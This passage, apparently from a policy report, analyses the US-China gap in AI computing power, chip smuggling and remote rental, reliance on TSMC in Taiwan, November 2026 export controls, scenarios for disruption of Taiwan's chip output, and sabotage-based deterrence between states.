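Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI computing power vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent, measured by electric power. The share is presumably higher by this measure because the chips in China do less computing per watt. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

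Smuggled and rented chips make up much of what Chinese labs use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute from remote access to chips abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The United States could cut off rented chips far more quickly than China could replace them.

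### What each country can make

China makes few AI chips at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

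Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect much more from Chinese factories. They write that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, will almost certainly be able to produce millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Both estimates could be right, because an AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, which South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

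The investment bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. The share could rise that much with little growth in domestic production if foreign supply fell sharply. For example, if Chinese buyers got 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones in 2025, then 45 domestic and 5 foreign ones in 2028 would make the domestic share 90 percent.

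The United States designs most AI chips but depends on TSMC to make them (Section 1). *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) points out that chips made at TSMC's new Arizona plant would still have to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging until Arizona could do it too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

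TSMC's American plans have since grown to about ten plants and $250 billion, according to a New York Times report cited in Goldstein's *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026). President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* casts doubt on whether the new plants will matter in time, partly because of labor and water shortages. Plants alone would not be enough either, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan.

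Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as that of the United States. The estimate traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so it covers far more than AI. A halt in chip supply from Taiwan would therefore probably reduce planned AI compute more in the United States and damage other industries more in China.

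### Four things that could happen to Taiwan's output

The table compares the two countries' positions in AI compute. A country can gain on its rival while losing a great deal itself.

| What happens to Taiwan's output | Who gains relative to the other | Over what period | What makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses it | China, if its own plants keep running | Little change for about two years, more after three to five | Fighting that reaches the fabs, or a major earthquake |
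| China captures it | China, if it can run the plants | Several years | A quick surrender, engineers who stay, and foreign suppliers who keep servicing the machines |
| The United States trades access to it for a settlement | China | Months for chips, years for chipmaking tools | A blockade or other pressure short of war, and American leaders who see chips as ordinary exports |
| The United States and its partners withhold it from China | The United States | Immediately, until Chinese production grows | A shortage at home, and partners who enforce the controls |

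If everyone loses access to the disrupted supply, the change in the US lead over China depends on how fast Chinese production grows. Suppose the world has 100 chips, 72 in the United States and 10 in China. About 62 of the 100 arrived in the past year (Section 1). If Nvidia supplied 60 percent of those, or about 37, and Huawei made 4 percent as much as Nvidia, Huawei made about 1.5.

Epoch AI's forecast implies slow growth for Huawei. If Nvidia's output grew about 2.5-fold a year, in line with total sales of AI compute (Section 1), it would be about six times larger in 2028. If Huawei's share fell from 4 percent to 1 percent over the same period, its output would grow only about 25 percent a year. The next table uses that rate and a much more optimistic one, and leaves out chip failures.

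| American supply | Huawei's output | Ratio after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | Grows 25% a year | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| No new chips | Doubles every year | 6.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| A tenth of the world's old supply | Grows 25% a year | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| A tenth of the world's old supply | Doubles every year | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

The United States starts with 7.2 times as much compute as China, so the ratio barely changes in the first year. China would nearly match American compute only if its factories expanded very quickly and the disruption lasted about five years. Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's production range from 20 months to 15 years (Section 4).

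The table may overstate China's position, because a war could cut off the foreign memory and tools that Chinese chipmakers need and would probably end China's access to rented American chips. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

**China captures Taiwan's chip plants.** *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a shooting war would destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing, and that China would have great difficulty getting TSMC's employees to cooperate. A commenter on the post adds that Taiwan imports its lithography machines, so captured plants would still depend on foreign suppliers. But even low output could matter. If the captured plants made a tenth of the world's previous supply, China would get about six chips a year, increasing its stock of 10 by more than half in the first year.

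**The United States could trade technology access for chip supply.** China might blockade Taiwan or seize its outlying islands to extract concessions without a full invasion. The same post suggests that the United States might respond by loosening export controls, or by giving China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced lithography machines. American companies would then keep their chip supply and continue to progress, but their lead would shrink.

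*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, includes a scenario in which the Trump administration takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In that scenario, the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if Chinese chip production also expands successfully.

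### What happens when the United States withholds chips

The United States sharply tightened its export controls in November 2026 by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centers (Section 3). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to BIS (2026).

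Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s, citing TechCrunch. Training Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models of early 2026, would have taken about 3,000 similar chips for three months (Section 7), or 750 for about a year.

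The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If a foreign data center starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit, its owner needs authorization, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

Chinese companies expected to feel the effect quickly. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its chip shortage could worsen over the next two years. Both companies are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are more vulnerable because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors.

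In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the United States also stops chip smuggling and withdraws licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200, and its compute lead over China in 2027 doubles from 6-fold to 12-fold. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If China lost the quarter of its compute that it rents and the fifth that it smuggles, it would keep about 55 percent, and a 6-fold gap would become 11-fold. But chips already smuggled into China would keep working, so the full effect would take time.

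By 2030, the gap in this scenario is 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows quickly. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will more likely follow a muddled path between strict enforcement and a deal, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

### Why scarcity makes each export look like a loss

When chip factories are full, a chip sold to a rival is one that domestic companies cannot buy. CNAS argues that this holds even for older chips like the H200, because it uses the same TSMC wafers, memory and packaging as newer chips.

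A small transfer can also matter much more to the buyer than to the seller's own companies. In the example above, about 45 of the 62 chips delivered in the past year would have gone to the United States and 6 to China. If the United States had let China have three of its chips, American deliveries would have fallen by 7 percent and Chinese deliveries would have risen by half. An American company might consider the loss minor, while a government focused on the race would see a large gain for its rival.

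Trade becomes unstable under these conditions, as it did with Nvidia's H200 chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration stopped refusing sales of the chip to China by default, and in January it began to consider them case by case, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. Exporters had to certify that sales would not divert capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify this while all AI chips compete for the same inputs. When the sales stalled in March, Nvidia moved the capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips for American customers (Section 1).

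China has also in effect blocked imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips, although Hindustan Times reports that a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong and could ease a shortage. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The November US rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept orders from Chinese chip designers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Both governments were therefore working to separate Chinese designers from Taiwan's factories.

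Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, and that tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry. CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on that industry and that selling chips does not create lasting dependence. The slack in the chip market in late November 2026 (Section 3) weakens CNAS's argument that every exported chip is one fewer for American companies, but it does not affect the separate argument that exports help a rival.

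Scarcity also puts pressure on countries that make or host the chips. Taiwan plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled exports, which would make sending them to China without permission a crime, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Offenders would face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Taiwanese prosecutors currently have to charge smugglers under other laws. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the plan to commitments Taiwan made in a trade deal with the United States, but did not say when it would take effect.

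### Do chips protect Taiwan or endanger it?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack, because a war would cut off chips that both China and the rest of the world need. Taiwan's officials also hope the industry gives the United States a reason to defend the island.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that AI is turning Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection its chip industry gives it against a Chinese attack, into a target. Export controls have reduced what China gets from Taiwan's best factories, so China has less to lose if they stop. A stoppage would hurt the United States more, because its AI lead depends on those factories. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, stopping the factories could look like a way to catch up. They would also have a reason to act soon, because TSMC's plants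 in Arizona will eventually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

In her Council on Foreign Relations article, Sherry Hsiao argues that Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. Chinese leaders saw unification as part of national renewal long before advanced language models existed, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it. Hsiao reasons that if China wanted TSMC's factories, it would not be preparing to stop its companies from using them. On this view, AI has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing.

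This is strong evidence against a war to capture the fabs, but weaker evidence against a war to deny them to the United States, the motive that worries Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. If China no longer needed TSMC, it would lose less by stopping its production. The two articles also agree on more than their titles suggest, since Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decision and see AI as an added incentive.

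That incentive may be small if compute brings gradual gains. In Rhodium Group's scenario with slow Chinese production, strict controls widen the compute gap from 12-fold in 2027 to 17-fold in 2030. If a war stopped new chips for both countries in 2027, the gap would stay at 12-fold. If each doubling of effective compute lengthens time horizons by 37 percent, as estimated in Section 5, the war would spare China a disadvantage of only about 17 percent in time horizon, or about 37 percent if the extra American compute would also have improved American methods by a similar factor.

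A leader who believed that AI would soon improve itself without human help might reach a different conclusion, because even a small lead could then become permanent. Rhodium Group describes this as the central dispute in American policy. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has a limited time to use its lead, while Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and others see self-improvement as another step in normal development. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which view it holds. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing may consider talk of human-level AI exaggerated, since it puts much of its effort into applications such as robotics.

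The shield also depends on how the United States would respond to an attack. Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify a war with a nuclear power, and warns that the company's American investments could draw the United States into one. With more production in Arizona, China would gain less by stopping Taiwan's plants, but the United States would also have less economic reason to defend them.

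Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes how each side's precautions can raise tensions. China tries to escape its dependence on foreign compute, the United States relies more heavily on Taiwan while trying to bring production home, and Taiwan works to stay indispensable.

### From rationing to sabotage

In a severe shortage, governments might decide who gets the remaining chips. Most simply, they could reserve them for the military or a few chosen labs, but they could also go further and take control of a lab. The 2026 evidence shows states taking more control of chips, but does not show them taking over labs. American national security officials wrote the November rule, Chinese officials obstructed imports of a chip Chinese labs could have used, and Nvidia announced technology to track where its chips are.

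A government that controlled both chips and labs could direct more compute to a single project, so the largest training runs might suffer less from a shortage. It would also have more reason to keep the project secret, and its rivals would have more trouble judging how close it was to a breakthrough.

Secrecy matters because some strategists want states to deter each other by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centers. Because each state expects this, none tries. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list this among several ideas borrowed from nuclear strategy.

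A supply shock would make this kind of sabotage more effective, because new deliveries would not replace the destroyed chips (Section 1). The threat of sabotage would be more frightening, but a state that feared losing the race would also gain more by carrying it out.

Because the United States has more chips, it would gain an advantage if both sides lost the same number. If each side destroyed three of the other's chips in the example above, the United States would have 69 left and China 7, so the ratio would rise from 7.2 to about 10. China would do better by destroying the same share of American chips as it lost, but that would require attacks on many more sites. A war could also spread to the factories. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that the United States might bomb Chinese fabs if China bombed TSMC's, or that China might disable American fabs with cyberattacks and provoke retaliation.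 That might leave nobody making advanced chips.

Deterrence also requires each side to know who caused the damage. A fire at a fab or a power failure at a large data center could look like sabotage during a crisis. If a government retaliated before it knew the cause, an accident could start the attacks that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

### Reasons for restraint

China's exposure to chip shocks gives it a strong economic reason to keep Taiwan's factories running, even if a shutdown would slow the rate at which its AI labs fall behind. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that China's economy is fragile and that corruption scandals and limited combat experience raise doubts about its army's readiness.

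The United States also depends on China. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), American chipmakers get more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, which also holds about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. American electronics contain Chinese circuit boards, and *Chained to China* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025) warns that the United States may soon depend on China for older types of chips too. During a worldwide shortage, China could slow the recovery of American factories by withholding these supplies.

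Dependence can also provoke conflict. China imposed unprecedented export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American technology restrictions, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick interpret the controls as a sign that Beijing had become more willing to escalate. They also expect China's leverage to weaken over time, which would give it a reason to use that leverage early. Fear of retaliation has still restrained the United States somewhat, if Rhodium Group is right that this fear is why it will stop short of full enforcement.

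The United States and China also have a way to talk about AI. In May 2026 they agreed on the importance of safety measures, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." During a supply shock, an incident channel could let one side explain a fire or power failure before the other mistook it for an attack.

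The talks have not stopped the competition over chips. The November rule appeared days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Some supporters of controls see no contradiction between controls and talks, because they hope a larger lead would let the United States slow its own labs safely. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans have repeatedly described China as catching up. Qian attributes this partly to people mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts." If leaders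 think this way, a wider gap from export controls might not persuade the United States to slow down, though it would put more pressure on China.

A shock that halted chip deliveries worldwide could confuse this debate further. Chinese models' lag in months would grow as progress slowed, even if the capability gap stayed the same (Section 7). Americans could wrongly conclude that they had more time, and Chinese leaders that they were losing the race.

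An earthquake that stopped all of TSMC's production would probably be the easiest crisis to contain. The United States and China could not blame each other or get the missing chips by pressuring Taiwan, and the compute gap between them would hardly change for a year or two. A partial loss could be more dangerous. If half of the production survived, the United States would have a strong reason to claim it for American companies and their allies, and China would see the remaining chips go to its rival.

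Restraint would be even harder in a blockade, because the factories would survive and each side could hope to control them. Restraint would depend on whether the United States was willing to bargain over chip access and whether China would accept chips as part of a settlement. China's effective block on the H200 suggests that by late 2026 Beijing put self-sufficiency ahead of buying more American chips, so an offer of chips might be a weaker concession than it would have been a few years earlier.
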